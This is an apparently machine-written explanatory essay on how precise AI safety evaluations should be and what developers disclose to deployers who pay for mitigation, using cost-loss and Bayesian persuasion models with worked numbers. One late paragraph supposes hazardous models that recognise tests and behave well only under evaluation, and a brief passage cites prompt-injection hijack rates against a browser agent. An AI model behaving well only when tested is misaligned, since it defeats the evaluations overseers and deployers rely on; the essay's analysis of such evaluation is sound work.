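# How precise safety evaluations should be, and what to disclose, when users must pay for protection

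## The parties, the choice to mitigate and the meaning of precision

Many companies that develop AI models test them for faulty or dangerous behaviour before release and publish part of what they find. The firms and people who use the models can protect themselves against the remaining hazards, but doing so takes money or time, or means losing some of the functions they wanted. A developer therefore has to decide how accurate its safety tests should be, and how much of the results to disclose to users who must give something up to act on them. Economists have studied similar problems for decades. A review of one branch of that work, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), lists bank stress tests, school grades and medical tests among its applications.

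An airline might want a chatbot on its website to answer questions about refunds, but wrong answers can cost it money. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a bereavement discount was available after booking, and in February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the answer (IBTimes Australia, *AI Safety for Business*). An airline could have an employee check every answer before the customer sees it, but that would cancel much of the saving that the chatbot was meant to bring.

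The airline's staff read the developer's safety report for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model released in September 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the model answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor but also gave slightly more wrong answers. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, it did better than its predecessor on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Anthropic adds that these session scores are most useful for comparing models. The airline must use the report and what it knows about its own customers to judge whether this chatbot is likely enough to misstate the refund rules to justify paying for human review.

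### Who moves, and in what order

The developer builds the model, evaluates it and decides what to say about its risks. The airline is a deployer, meaning a firm or user that runs the model and decides whether to pay for protection. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) has nearly the same parties, with one model provider and several competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancellations. Its basic version assumes that only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, since the provider does not fully control how they deploy the model.

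Third parties are everyone else a failure can hurt. The law partly determines which losses fall on them and which fall on the deployer. The Air Canada ruling shifted a customer's loss to the deployer, but a customer who believes a wrong answer and never complains bears the loss alone.

Mitigation here means any costly protective action by the deployer, such as adding human review, limiting the chatbot to a few topics, patching the software around it, delaying the launch or switching the chatbot off. Deployers do use the drastic options. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey, commissioned by the communications company Sinch, in which 74% of more than 2,500 industry leaders said they had shut down or rolled back a customer-facing AI agent. The most common reason was exposure of customer data, ahead of made-up answers and brand damage.

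The developer first chooses a test, runs it and sees the result. It then discloses all of the result, some of it or nothing. The deployer reads whatever the developer has disclosed and decides whether to pay for mitigation. After that, the model either causes harm or does not. By the time the deployer learns for certain that a model was hazardous, it is too late to protect against the loss.

### When protection is worth its cost

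Some invented numbers illustrate the deployer's choice. Suppose one model in ten is hazardous, so the deployer's prior, the probability it assigns before any test to this model being hazardous, is 0.1. A hazardous model costs an unprotected deployer D = 100 (the average loss, if the hazard causes harm only some of the time). Mitigation costs c = 20 and prevents the whole loss. The deployer wants the lowest expected cost.

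Write p for the deployer's current belief. Without mitigation it expects to lose p × 100. With mitigation it pays 20 whatever the model turns out to be. Mitigation is the cheaper course when

p × D > c, that is, when p > c/D = 20/100 = 0.2.

This 0.2 is the mitigation threshold. At the prior of 0.1, the deployer expects to lose 10 if it does nothing and would have to spend 20 to avoid that loss, so it does nothing. This is sensible, even though one deployer in ten will regret it.

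The rule comes from weather forecasting. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits it to Thompson and Brier (1955) and states that a forecast user should protect when the probability of bad weather is greater than C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss. Carter also points out a problem with yes-or-no forecasts. A forecaster who predicts rain whenever it is more likely than not in effect assumes that every user has a threshold of 0.5. A user with a threshold of 0.2 who hears "no rain" may still need to protect, because the probability of rain could be anything up to 0.5. Deployers' thresholds also differ. The airline's depends on its wages and refund rules, for example. A developer that announces only whether a model is "safe enough" has chosen a single threshold for every deployer.

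Unlike in the example, real mitigation rarely prevents the whole loss. If human review stopped only half of it, the threshold would double to 0.4, because the same 20 spent on review would prevent a loss of only 50. Deployers may also struggle to find out which mitigations work. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, analysed 265 documents that accompany open-source models and found that advice on reducing risks was scarce and not concrete enough to act on.

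The other simplification is that the deployer cares only about its average cost. A small firm that a single large loss could ruin would protect at beliefs lower than 0.2. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which the hazard occurs one time in 30, protection costs a tenth of the loss, and the forecaster can adjust how readily the system issues warnings. Average losses were lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8% of harmless occasions, but the best rate for limiting unusually large losses was 23%.

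### What a test result does to the deployer's belief

Suppose the developer now runs a test that flags 90% of hazardous models and wrongly flags 10% of benign ones. A warning about a benign model is a false alarm, and a reassuring result for a hazardous model is a missed hazard. The results are easiest to understand by imagining 1,000 models going through the test.

| | Warning | Clean result | All models |
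|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | 10 (missed hazards) | 100 |
| Benign | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Share that is hazardous | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.1 |

Of the 180 models that draw a warning, 90 are hazardous. A warning therefore lifts the deployer's belief from 0.1 to 0.5, and not to 0.9, as the test's 90% detection rate might suggest. Benign models are so much more common that a 10% error rate among them produces as many warnings as all the real hazards do. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer directly:

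(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5.

A clean result lowers the belief to 10/820, or about 0.012. The belief after a result is called the posterior. The deployer now mitigates after a warning, because 0.5 is above the threshold of 0.2, but still does nothing after a clean result, because 0.012 is below it. A deployer whose protection cost 60 would have a threshold of 0.6 and would do nothing in either case.

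The rule has a second form that makes tests easier to compare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) multiplies the prior odds that the model is hazardous by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is hazardous divided by its probability if the model is benign. In the example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and a warning has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a warning brings the odds to even.

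The average of the posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior (0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 is about 0.1). Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves this for any audience that understands how the messages come about and updates by Bayes' rule. A developer therefore cannot make such a deployer more confident on average by choosing tests or wording reports, and a clean result reassures the deployer only because the same test could have produced a warning.

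### Precision means two error rates

The precision that matters to a deployer is how well an evaluation separates hazardous models from benign ones. Measuring it requires both the rate of missed hazards and the rate of false alarms. Both rates are 10% in the example test.

Machine-learning researchers use the word differently, to mean the share of warnings that are right. They call the share of real risks that the warnings cover recall. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) follows this usage. The example test has a recall of 90% but a machine-learning precision of only 50%. This precision also depends on the prior. If one model in 100 were hazardous instead of one in ten, the same test would give 9 correct warnings for every 99 false ones, and the share of correct warnings would fall to about 8%. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The example test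 classifies 90% of models correctly, but when one model in ten is hazardous, so would a test that declared every model benign.

A deployer cannot use Bayes' rule if the developer reports only one of the two error rates. Kaur makes this complaint about the "attack success rate", a common headline figure in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. Suppose the testers succeed against 90% of hazardous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones. The headline figure looks as impressive as before, but with the prior of 0.1, a success now raises the deployer's belief that the model is hazardous only to about 0.105, far short of the threshold.

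Clean results need the same care. Kaur considers a benchmark of 520 prompts that yields no harmful answers. If a hazardous model answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model does so once in 2,000, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, and the deployer's belief that the model is hazardous falls only from 0.1 to about 0.08. If both rates are ten times higher, the same result lowers that belief to below 0.01. Sharper tests help more than additional prompts do. By Kaur's calculation, a clean result from one testing campaign with the example's 90% and 10% rates provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the lower harm rates.

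### Testing, disclosing and committing

"Transparency" usually refers to three decisions that a developer can make separately: how precise a test to run, how much of the result to publish, and whether to bind itself to a policy on both before it knows the result. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested its Llama 3.1 model for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but had published only one sentence on the outcome. A deployer could not tell from that sentence whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off, or how thorough the test had been.

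*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results at release, and that only IBM released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce. Developers that do publish results vary in how much they report. The technology news site VentureBeat compared two developers' reports on attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 said that 31.5% of attempts to hijack its browser agent succeeded with safeguards off and 0.5% with them on. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 had one section, which covered already known attacks and gave a robustness score. VentureBeat took this to mean that OpenAI had measured less, but someone who had only the report could not rule out that OpenAI had measured more than it published.

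Commitment is harder to see from outside because it depends on what the developer could have done but did not. A developer commits when it fixes the test and the reporting rule before it knows the result and cannot change them later. A promise to publish is not a commitment if the developer can quietly drop it after a bad result.

Different families of models cover different parts of this problem. Cost-loss models, from forecasting, take the report as given and are used to work out how good the forecast needs to be. Information design, also called Bayesian persuasion, assumes full commitment, so the test and the report are a single choice, which the deployer can see before the result arrives. Models of verifiable disclosure have no such commitment. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025), for example, the sender already knows the truth and picks which true statement to make about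 it. Cheap-talk models have no commitment and no way to check claims, and Little shows that a sender who always wants the same reaction from the audience then persuades nobody. In *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022), an intermediate case, the sender commits to the test but can say anything about the result. Signalling models replace reports with actions that burden a safe developer less than an unsafe one. Frechette (2017) sorts cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion by whether the receiver can verify the message and whether the sender can commit.

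This needs theory largely because the developer and the deployer often want different things. A warning may lose the developer a sale, send the deployer to a competitor with a less candid report, or become evidence in a lawsuit. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what protects an organisation from legal or reputational consequences if it discloses a risk before a mitigation exists. They warned that without such protection, the organisation may have strong reasons to suppress the information. But reputation can also be a reason to disclose, since a developer that hides a hazard may lose trust when the hazard comes to light. Some of the harm may also fall on people who neither buy nor sell the model, and their losses are not part of the 100 that the deployer weighs against the cost of protection.

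## What a more precise evaluation is worth to the party that must pay

In the simplest case, the developer and the deployer both want the lowest total of mitigation costs and losses. The developer then has no reason to hide a bad result or soften a warning, but it still has to decide how precise a test to run and how much detail to report. Its choices are a benchmark for developers with other interests.

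### When one test is better for everybody

Test B is a "garbling" of test A if a developer could produce results like those of B by changing some of A's results at random, without knowing which models are hazardous. The statistician David Blackwell proved that A is at least as useful as B to every rational decision maker, whatever their prior and their costs, exactly when B is a garbling of A. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, dates the result to two papers from 1951 and 1953.

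*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a set of lecture notes, gives a full proof. A deployer with A's results could scramble them itself and then act as it would have on B, so having A cannot leave it worse off than having B. The harder half of the proof shows that if B is not a garbling of A, some decision maker would rather have B.

The test in the running example flags 90% of hazardous models and 10% of benign ones. If the developer randomly changed about 34% of the clean results to warnings and about 4% of the warnings to clean results, the test would still flag 90% of hazardous models, but it would also flag 40% of benign ones. No rational deployer could gain from this change.

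### What a test saves the deployer

Without a test, the deployer in the example does nothing and expects to lose 10. With a perfect test, it would pay 20 for the one model in ten that is hazardous and nothing for the others, an average of 2 per model. A perfect test is therefore worth 8 to this deployer, and no test can be worth more.

The 90%/10% test produces warnings for 18% of models, so mitigation costs 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 on average. The test also misses a hazard in 1% of models, which adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, for a total of 4.6.

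| Share flagged: hazardous / benign | Belief after a warning | Expected cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 10 | 0 |
| 90% / 40% | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The test with 40% false alarms saves the deployer nothing. A warning doubles the deployer's belief, but only to 0.2, the threshold at which mitigating costs the same as doing nothing. Information is valuable to this deployer only if it moves the belief past the threshold, so that a different action becomes cheaper.

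Write t for the share of hazardous models that the test flags and f for the share of benign ones. The saving is then

8t − 18f, or zero if that is negative.

The 8 is the 80 saved by each hazard caught (the loss of 100 minus the 20 spent on mitigation) multiplied by the one-in-ten chance that a model is hazardous. The 18 is the 20 wasted on each false alarm multiplied by the nine-in-ten chance that a model is benign. Cutting the false alarm rate by one percentage point therefore saves the deployer 0.18, while catching one percentage point more of the hazards saves only 0.08. A missed hazard costs four times as much as a false alarm, but benign models are nine times as common as hazardous ones. A developer that worked only on catching the last few hazards could neglect the improvement this deployer needs more.

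The lecture notes give an example of information with no value. Someone has to guess which of two equally likely possibilities is true, using a test that is right 75% of the time. A second, independent run of the test is worth nothing. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the odds are even again, so switching doesn't help. In the running example, a second run does help the deployer if the errors in the two runs are independent, because the deployer can then mitigate only when both runs give a warning. This cuts its expected cost from 4.6 to 3.7.

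Blackwell's theorem does not rank every pair of tests. A stricter test might flag only 60% of hazardous models and 1% of benign ones. A deployer whose mitigation costs 20 would have an expected cost of about 5.4 with this test, so it prefers the original. A deployer whose mitigation costs 60 ignores warnings from the original test. A warning from the stricter test raises its estimate of the probability of hazard to 0.87, above the 0.6 threshold for mitigating, and its expected cost falls from 10 to about 8.1. A developer that serves both deployers cannot call either test more precise without deciding whose costs matter more, unless it can afford to run both.

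### Deployers that follow a fixed rule

Blackwell's guarantee also assumes that the deployer picks the action with the lowest expected loss after every result, which many organisations cannot do. Suppose company policy requires human review after any warning, and the test flags 90% of hazardous models and 50% of benign ones. The deployer spends 10.8 on review and loses another 1 to missed hazards, for a total of 11.8. It would have lost only 10 if it had no test or were free to ignore the warnings.

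Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, study this problem for experimenters whose data other people will use, such as a drug company whose trial a regulator judges by a preset statistical test. They split the experimenter's expected loss into the loss under the best possible action and the extra loss due to the rule (10 and 1.8 in the example). They also prove that, for rules that depend only on the belief after the test, more information is guaranteed not to hurt the experimenter if and only if the expected loss, plotted against the belief, is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never lies above it.

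A deployer that always picks the cheapest action has a concave cost curve. Its expected cost rises steadily until the belief reaches 0.2, then stays flat at 20. Under the company policy, the cost jumps from 10 to 20 as soon as the belief passes the prior of 0.1, which violates the condition.

People can also use information badly even when no policy forces them to. In *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) define the value of information as how much seeing it lowers a human decision maker's expected loss. This value can be negative. They prove that when there is a limit on how often information can be shown, the best policy is to show it in the cases where its value is positive and largest.

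### How many grades a report needs

An aligned developer can leave out a lot of detail without making deployers worse off. Suppose every deployer either mitigates or does nothing, and each mitigates when the probability of a hazard is above 0.2. Then one pass/fail bit is enough, where "fail" means that the probability given the evidence is above 0.2. More detail would not change what any deployer does.

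Deployers with different thresholds need more grades. K thresholds divide the range of beliefs from 0 to 1 into K + 1 intervals, and no deployer changes its action within an interval. So they need at most K + 1 grades to decide as well as they would with the complete result.

Suppose the developer runs the 90%/10% test three times, with independent errors, for two deployers whose mitigation costs 20 and 60.

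| Warnings in three runs | Share of models | Probability of a hazard | Cost 20, threshold 0.2 | Cost 60, threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4% | 0.99 | Mitigates | Mitigates |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.5 | Mitigates | Does nothing |
| 0 or 1 | 87.8% | 0.003 | Does nothing | Does nothing |

With three grades, both deployers can decide as well as they would with the full result, but a pass/fail report would hurt one of them. If the developer fails only models with three warnings, the deployer with the cheaper mitigation goes unprotected after two warnings, and its expected cost rises from about 2.7 to 4.2. If the developer also fails models with two warnings, the other deployer buys protection it would have declined given the full result, and its expected cost rises from about 7.1 to 7.6.

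Coarse grades are harmless only if the developer knows the thresholds at which deployers would pay for protection. Deployers that have run their own tests also start from different beliefs, so even those with equal costs can have reason to respond differently to the same grade. A developer that does not know who will use its report is safer publishing the result itself, along with the false-positive and false-negative rates.

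Some developers have published coarse grades. Bowen and colleagues noted that Anthropic reported whether its Claude 3 and 3.5 models had crossed specific performance thresholds, and they recommended that other companies report at least this much.

### When mitigation comes in degrees

Deployers can often mitigate a little or a lot. An airline might have employees check only the chatbot answers that involve large refunds, for example. Write m for the share of the expected loss that the deployer removes and q for its current belief that the model is hazardous. Assume that mitigation costs km²/2, so that each further step costs more than the one before. The deployer chooses m to minimise

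qD(1 − m) + km²/2.

A small increase in m saves qD and costs km per unit of m. The deployer should raise m until these are equal, at m = qD/k (provided this is at most 1). Its expected cost is then qD − q²D²/(2k).

A test changes q, so the developer needs the average of this cost over all possible results. The average of qD does not change, because posteriors average to the prior. Only the average of q² changes, and it exceeds the square of the prior by exactly the variance of the posterior. The value of a test is therefore

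D²/(2k) × Var(q).

The lecture notes contain the same kind of result for someone who estimates an unknown number and whose loss is the square of the error. The value of a noisy measurement is the variance of the estimate it leads to.

With D = 100 and k = 100, the deployer sets m equal to its belief. It expects a cost of 9.5 with no test and 5 with a perfect one. The 90%/10% test saves it about 1.8. The test with 40% false alarms, which was worthless to a deployer with only two options, now saves about 0.4, because even a small change in belief leads to a slightly better level of protection. Weak tests still save little, because halving the shift in belief quarters its value. Pass/fail grades also discard useful information here, because the best level of mitigation differs for every belief.

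### How much precision to buy

An aligned developer should keep testing until the next trial costs more than it saves all deployers combined. Let s be the share of a deployer's uncertainty that a test removes, measured as the variance of the posterior divided by its highest possible value (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the example). For the 90%/10% test, s is about 0.39. In the graded case, each deployer saves 4.5 × s.

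The cost of raising s depends on the test, but in a standard case it rises steeply. If a developer averages n independent measurements of an unknown quantity, and both the quantity and the measurement errors are normally distributed, the measurements remove a share n/(n + r) of the uncertainty, where r is the number needed to remove half of it. Removing 80% takes 4r measurements, 90% takes 9r and 99% takes 99r.

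Suppose, as an illustration, that this cost curve applies to the example, that r trials cost 18, and that 100 deployers use the model. The developer should maximise

450s − 18s/(1 − s).

The best choice satisfies (1 − s)² = 18/450 = 0.04, so s = 0.8, or 80%. Testing to that level costs 72 and saves the deployers 360. Raising s to 90% would save them another 45 but cost another 90. With 400 deployers, 90% would be the right level. A single deployer paying for its own tests would run none, because even perfect information would save it only 4.5 and the first few trials would cost more than they saved. A developer that tests once for everybody can therefore justify far more precision than any one of its customers.

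A deployer that can only mitigate or do nothing gets no benefit from weak tests, so the developer should either test well enough to change the deployer's action or not spend money on testing.

### What limits precision in practice

Measuring rare failures takes very large samples. A model that fails one time in 100 has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. After 300 clean trials, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At that limit, an airline chatbot that answers 100,000 questions a month could give up to 1,000 wrong answers. Lowering the limit to one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) warns that tight estimates of such rare failures take a prohibitive number of model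 runs.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim that a model lacks a capability as a hypothesis test in which the developer must rule out a success rate at or above some safety threshold. They argue that current evaluations readily show that a model can do something but rarely show rigorously that it cannot. Small samples are also a problem for good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, within a 1% limit, has only about a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the developer needs about 470 trials in total to support the claim that its failure rate is below 1%.

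More trials do not help if the testers are asking the wrong questions. Bowen and colleagues point out that safety evaluations give only a lower bound on risk, because testers cannot always draw out everything a model can do, and attackers keep finding new ways around safeguards. Even turning safeguards off for a test can be difficult. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues found that the models still refused some requests.

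In the running example, suppose the 10% of hazardous models that the test misses all have a fault that none of its questions cover. Repeating the test can eventually remove the false alarms, but it will never detect those models. However many runs the developer pays for, the deployer's expected cost then cannot fall below 2.8, compared with 2 for a perfect test.

Models that recognise tests are a worse problem, because a hazardous model may behave well only during tests. If half of the hazardous models the test would otherwise catch do this, the detection rate falls from 90% to 45% and the deployer's expected cost rises from 4.6 to 8.2. The probability of a hazard after a clean result rises from 0.012 to about 0.06. A deployer with very cheap mitigation and a threshold of 0.05 should then protect itself even after a clean result, but it will not if it trusts the published error rates. More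 trials of the same kind would only increase confidence in the wrong error rates. The developer needs tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence that does not depend on the model's behaviour under test.

### When early information destroys insurance

Blackwell's theorem applies to a single decision maker. It does not cover attackers who read the same report and adapt, or losses that fall on outsiders. Its conclusion also may not hold for a group of deployers that want to insure one another.

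Suppose the hazard depends on how each deployer has set up its chatbot, so that one deployer in ten will lose 100 and the others nothing. Nobody knows yet which deployers are affected, and mitigation is impossible. An insurer that makes no profit can cover everyone for a premium of 10 each, and deployers that dislike risk will pay it. If the developer announces who has the hazard before anyone has bought insurance, the affected deployers cannot get cover for less than 100, and the others no longer need it. The total loss is the same, but each deployer now faces a 10% chance of losing 100 instead of a certain cost of 10. If asked beforehand, they would all have voted against the announcement.

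Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a community of identical people who own claims to corn and don't know which of two harvests is coming. Someone who secretly learns which it is can trade on the information and raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns it, expected utility stays at 9.54, because nobody can do anything useful with the news. When people own different things, an announcement before they have traded also exposes them to a new risk, and Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay to prevent the announcement. *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* (Schlee, 2001) identifies conditions under which better information makes every participant in such a market worse off.

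This argument for secrecy is weaker in AI safety because the news is often useful. Hirshleifer noted that the added risk must be weighed against the benefit of better production decisions, and mitigation brings the same kind of benefit. Suppose a deployer has a wealth of 200 and logarithmic utility, a common model of moderate risk aversion. If mitigation costs 20, a perfect early test without insurance is equivalent to a certain cost of about 2.1, far less than a premium of 10. The deployer would prefer insurance without a test only if mitigation cost more than about 80.

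The conflict can also be removed if deployers buy insurance before the developer releases the results, because the insurer can then pay for mitigation wherever the test finds a hazard. With a perfect test and mitigation costing 20, the premium falls from 10 to 2 and nobody carries any risk. This works only if the insurer cannot cancel policies or raise premiums after a bad result.

Disclosing nothing before the sale may not work either. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, studied a regulator that knows how healthy individual banks are. Disclosure can destroy the banks' opportunities to share risk, but in some cases they will not share risk without it. Depending on the conditions, the regulator does best to reveal everything, nothing, or only whether a bank is above a cutoff, or to follow a more complicated rule.

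## Fixing the test and the reporting rule in advance

Developers often have interests that their deployers do not share. For example, a developer that also sells a monitoring service earns money whenever a deployer pays for mitigation, even if the model is benign. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that such a developer can still change what a fully rational deployer does, even when the deployer knows about this incentive, provided the developer commits to a public test and to reporting the result honestly.

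"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Three defendants in ten are guilty, so a perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Half of the incriminated defendants are then guilty, so the judge convicts them all, which is 60% of all defendants, despite knowing exactly how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

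### How the model works

The developer and the deployer start with the same prior. The developer announces a test by stating how often each result occurs for hazardous models and for benign ones. The deployer sees the test and its result, updates its belief by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If two actions tie, the deployer by assumption takes the one the developer prefers.

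As before, the deployer's posteriors must average to its prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so some test can produce any set of beliefs with the right average. The developer can therefore choose which beliefs it wants the deployer to hold, and how often, and then work out the error rates. If the deployer minimises its average cost, the test needs no more possible results than the deployer has actions, because the developer can merge results that lead to the same action. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink, 2022) gives exceptions for receivers that do not minimise an average cost, such as a firm that judges a risk by its worst plausible loss. In one example, the sender can persuade the receiver every time with three messages, but at most three times in eight with two.

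A graph of the developer's payoff against the deployer's belief that the model is hazardous, from 0 to 1, shows which beliefs are best for the developer. Each payoff is what the developer gets when the deployer acts on that belief. If the developer with the monitoring service gets 1 from mitigation and 0 otherwise, its payoff is 0 for beliefs below the mitigation threshold of 0.2 and 1 for beliefs at or above it.

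A string stretched tightly over the top of this graph would rise in a straight line from the bottom left corner to the point at belief 0.2 and height 1, then run flat. The string's height at the prior is the highest average payoff that any test can give the developer. The best test produces the beliefs at which the string touches the graph on either side of the prior. If the string touches the graph at the prior itself, the developer gains nothing by testing.

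Economists call this construction concavification, because the string follows the lowest concave curve that never goes below the graph. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) show that the method still works when testing costs money, provided the cost is proportional to how much uncertainty the test is expected to remove.

### A developer that wants every deployer to mitigate

In the running example, the prior is 0.1, where the string's height is 0.5. The string touches the graph at beliefs of 0 and 0.2, so the developer's best test produces each of these beliefs half the time.

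Out of 1,000 models, all 100 hazardous ones get a warning, and so do 400 of the 900 benign ones (44%). A model with a warning therefore has a 100 in 500, or 0.2, chance of being hazardous, which is just high enough for the deployer to mitigate. Because the deployer is indifferent at exactly 0.2, a developer that doesn't want to rely on the deployer's goodwill can give slightly fewer false alarms. The deployer mitigates half the time, compared with never if there were no test and 10% of the time with a perfect one.

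The deployer gains nothing from this test. It pays 20 per model to review half of all models, an average of 10 across all models, which is what it expected to lose without a test. A perfect test would have saved it 8, but with this one it spends all of that on reviewing benign models. Ignoring the warnings would also cost it 10, so it has no reason to ignore them.

The developer would choose this test even if a perfect one were free. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the sender, here the developer, is choosing how much to blur the best evidence it could produce. Suppose the best available test is the 90%/10% test from the earlier sections. The developer could commit to reporting a random 35% of its clean results as warnings. That would lower the belief after a warning from 0.5 to 0.2, and deployers would mitigate for 47% of models instead of 18%.

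### A developer that wants no deployer to mitigate

A developer that loses sales when deployers restrict or switch off its model has the opposite interest. At a prior of 0.1 it would rather not test, because deployers already choose not to mitigate. But suppose a serious accident with a similar model has raised the prior to 0.4. Without further evidence, every deployer now mitigates, at a cost of 20.

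This developer's graph is at 1 up to a belief of 0.2 and at 0 above it. The string is flat up to 0.2 and then slopes down to the bottom right corner. Its height at 0.4 is 0.75, so the best test reassures deployers three times out of four.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 models are hazardous. The test gives a reassuring result for all 600 benign models and for 150 (37.5%) of the hazardous ones. A deployer who sees this result estimates a 150 in 750 (20%) chance that its model is hazardous. That is exactly its threshold for paying for protection, and it does not pay.

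| | Developer wants mitigation, prior 0.1 | Developer opposes mitigation, prior 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous models that draw a warning | 100% | 62.5% |
| Benign models that draw a warning | 44% | 0% |
| Belief after a warning | 0.2 | 1 |
| Belief after reassurance | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mitigation with no test / this test / a perfect test | 0% / 50% / 10% | 100% / 25% / 40% |
| Deployer's expected cost with no test / this test / a perfect test | 10 / 10 / 2 | 20 / 20 / 8 |

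The deployer again saves nothing. On average, it spends 5 on mitigation and loses 15 to hazards that the test passed, a total of 20, which is what it would have paid to protect itself every time.

In each case, one of the two results is completely reliable. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, the receiver is certain that the action is right. A deployer can therefore trust a clean result from a developer that wants mitigation, and a warning from one that opposes it. The developer puts all the errors into the other result, adding them until the deployer is only just willing to act on it.

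### When the developer prefers to reveal everything

The developer that opposes mitigation in the example does not care about accidents. A real developer usually loses something when its model causes harm, if only in reputation. Suppose mitigation costs the developer 5 in revenue, while an unmitigated hazard causes a loss of 10 for the developer and 100 for the deployer.

The developer's graph starts at 0, slopes down to –2 as the belief approaches 0.2, then drops to –5 and stays there. A string stretched over this graph runs straight from 0 at the left edge to –5 at the right edge without touching the graph in between. The best test therefore leaves the deployer with a belief of either 0 or 1, whatever the prior. At a prior of 0.1, the developer expects to lose 1 without a test and 0.5 with a perfect test.

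When the evidence is unclear, this developer still disagrees with the deployer, because it wants mitigation only if the probability of a hazard is above 0.5, while the deployer wants it above 0.2. Once both know the truth, they agree, because both lose less by mitigating a hazardous model than by leaving it alone, and mitigating a benign model is a waste for both. When a model can only be hazardous or benign, a developer that dislikes mitigation will choose full disclosure whenever it would lose less from mitigation than from an unmitigated hazard.

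If the developer lost less than 5 from the hazard, it would prefer no mitigation even for a model it knew to be hazardous. At a prior of 0.4, its best test would then reassure deployers about 37.5% of hazardous models. A developer that bears 4.9 of the harm therefore misleads deployers as often as one that bears none. Small increases in a developer's losses from accidents may not make it more candid until those losses are large enough for it to prefer mitigation of a known hazard.

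### Hazards of different sizes

Most hazards vary in severity, so suppose the severity of a model's faults, measured by the loss to an unprotected deployer, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Mitigation still costs the deployer 20 and prevents the whole loss, so the deployer wants it whenever the expected severity is above 20. The developer still loses 5 from mitigation. If harm occurs, the developer also loses a tenth as much as the deployer does, so it wants mitigation only when the expected severity is above 50.

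When severity is between 20 and 50, the developer and deployer disagree about whether to mitigate even if both know the severity, and full disclosure is no longer the developer's best choice. Without a test, the expected severity is 50 and every deployer mitigates. The developer's best rule is to report "no action needed" for every severity up to 40 and issue a warning above that. Severity then averages 20 when the report is "no action needed", so the deployer is just willing not to mitigate. The developer would prefer to report "no action needed" up to 50, but the average would then be 25 and deployers would mitigate after either report.

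One model in five has a severity between 20 and 40. Deployers go without protection against these models, though they would have paid for it if they had known the exact severity. Deployers' expected cost is 20, the same as with no test, compared with 18 under full disclosure. The developer's expected cost is 3.8, compared with 4.2 under full disclosure and 5 with no test.

The result depends on how much of the harm the developer bears.

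| Harm to the developer, as a share of the deployer's loss | "No action needed" up to | Deployer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 20 |
| 20% | 25 | 18.1 |
| 25% | 20 | 18 |
| 50% | 10 | 18.5 |

At 25%, the developer uses the same threshold for a warning as the deployer would. At 50%, the developer is more cautious than the deployer and warns about some models for which mitigation isn't worth the cost.

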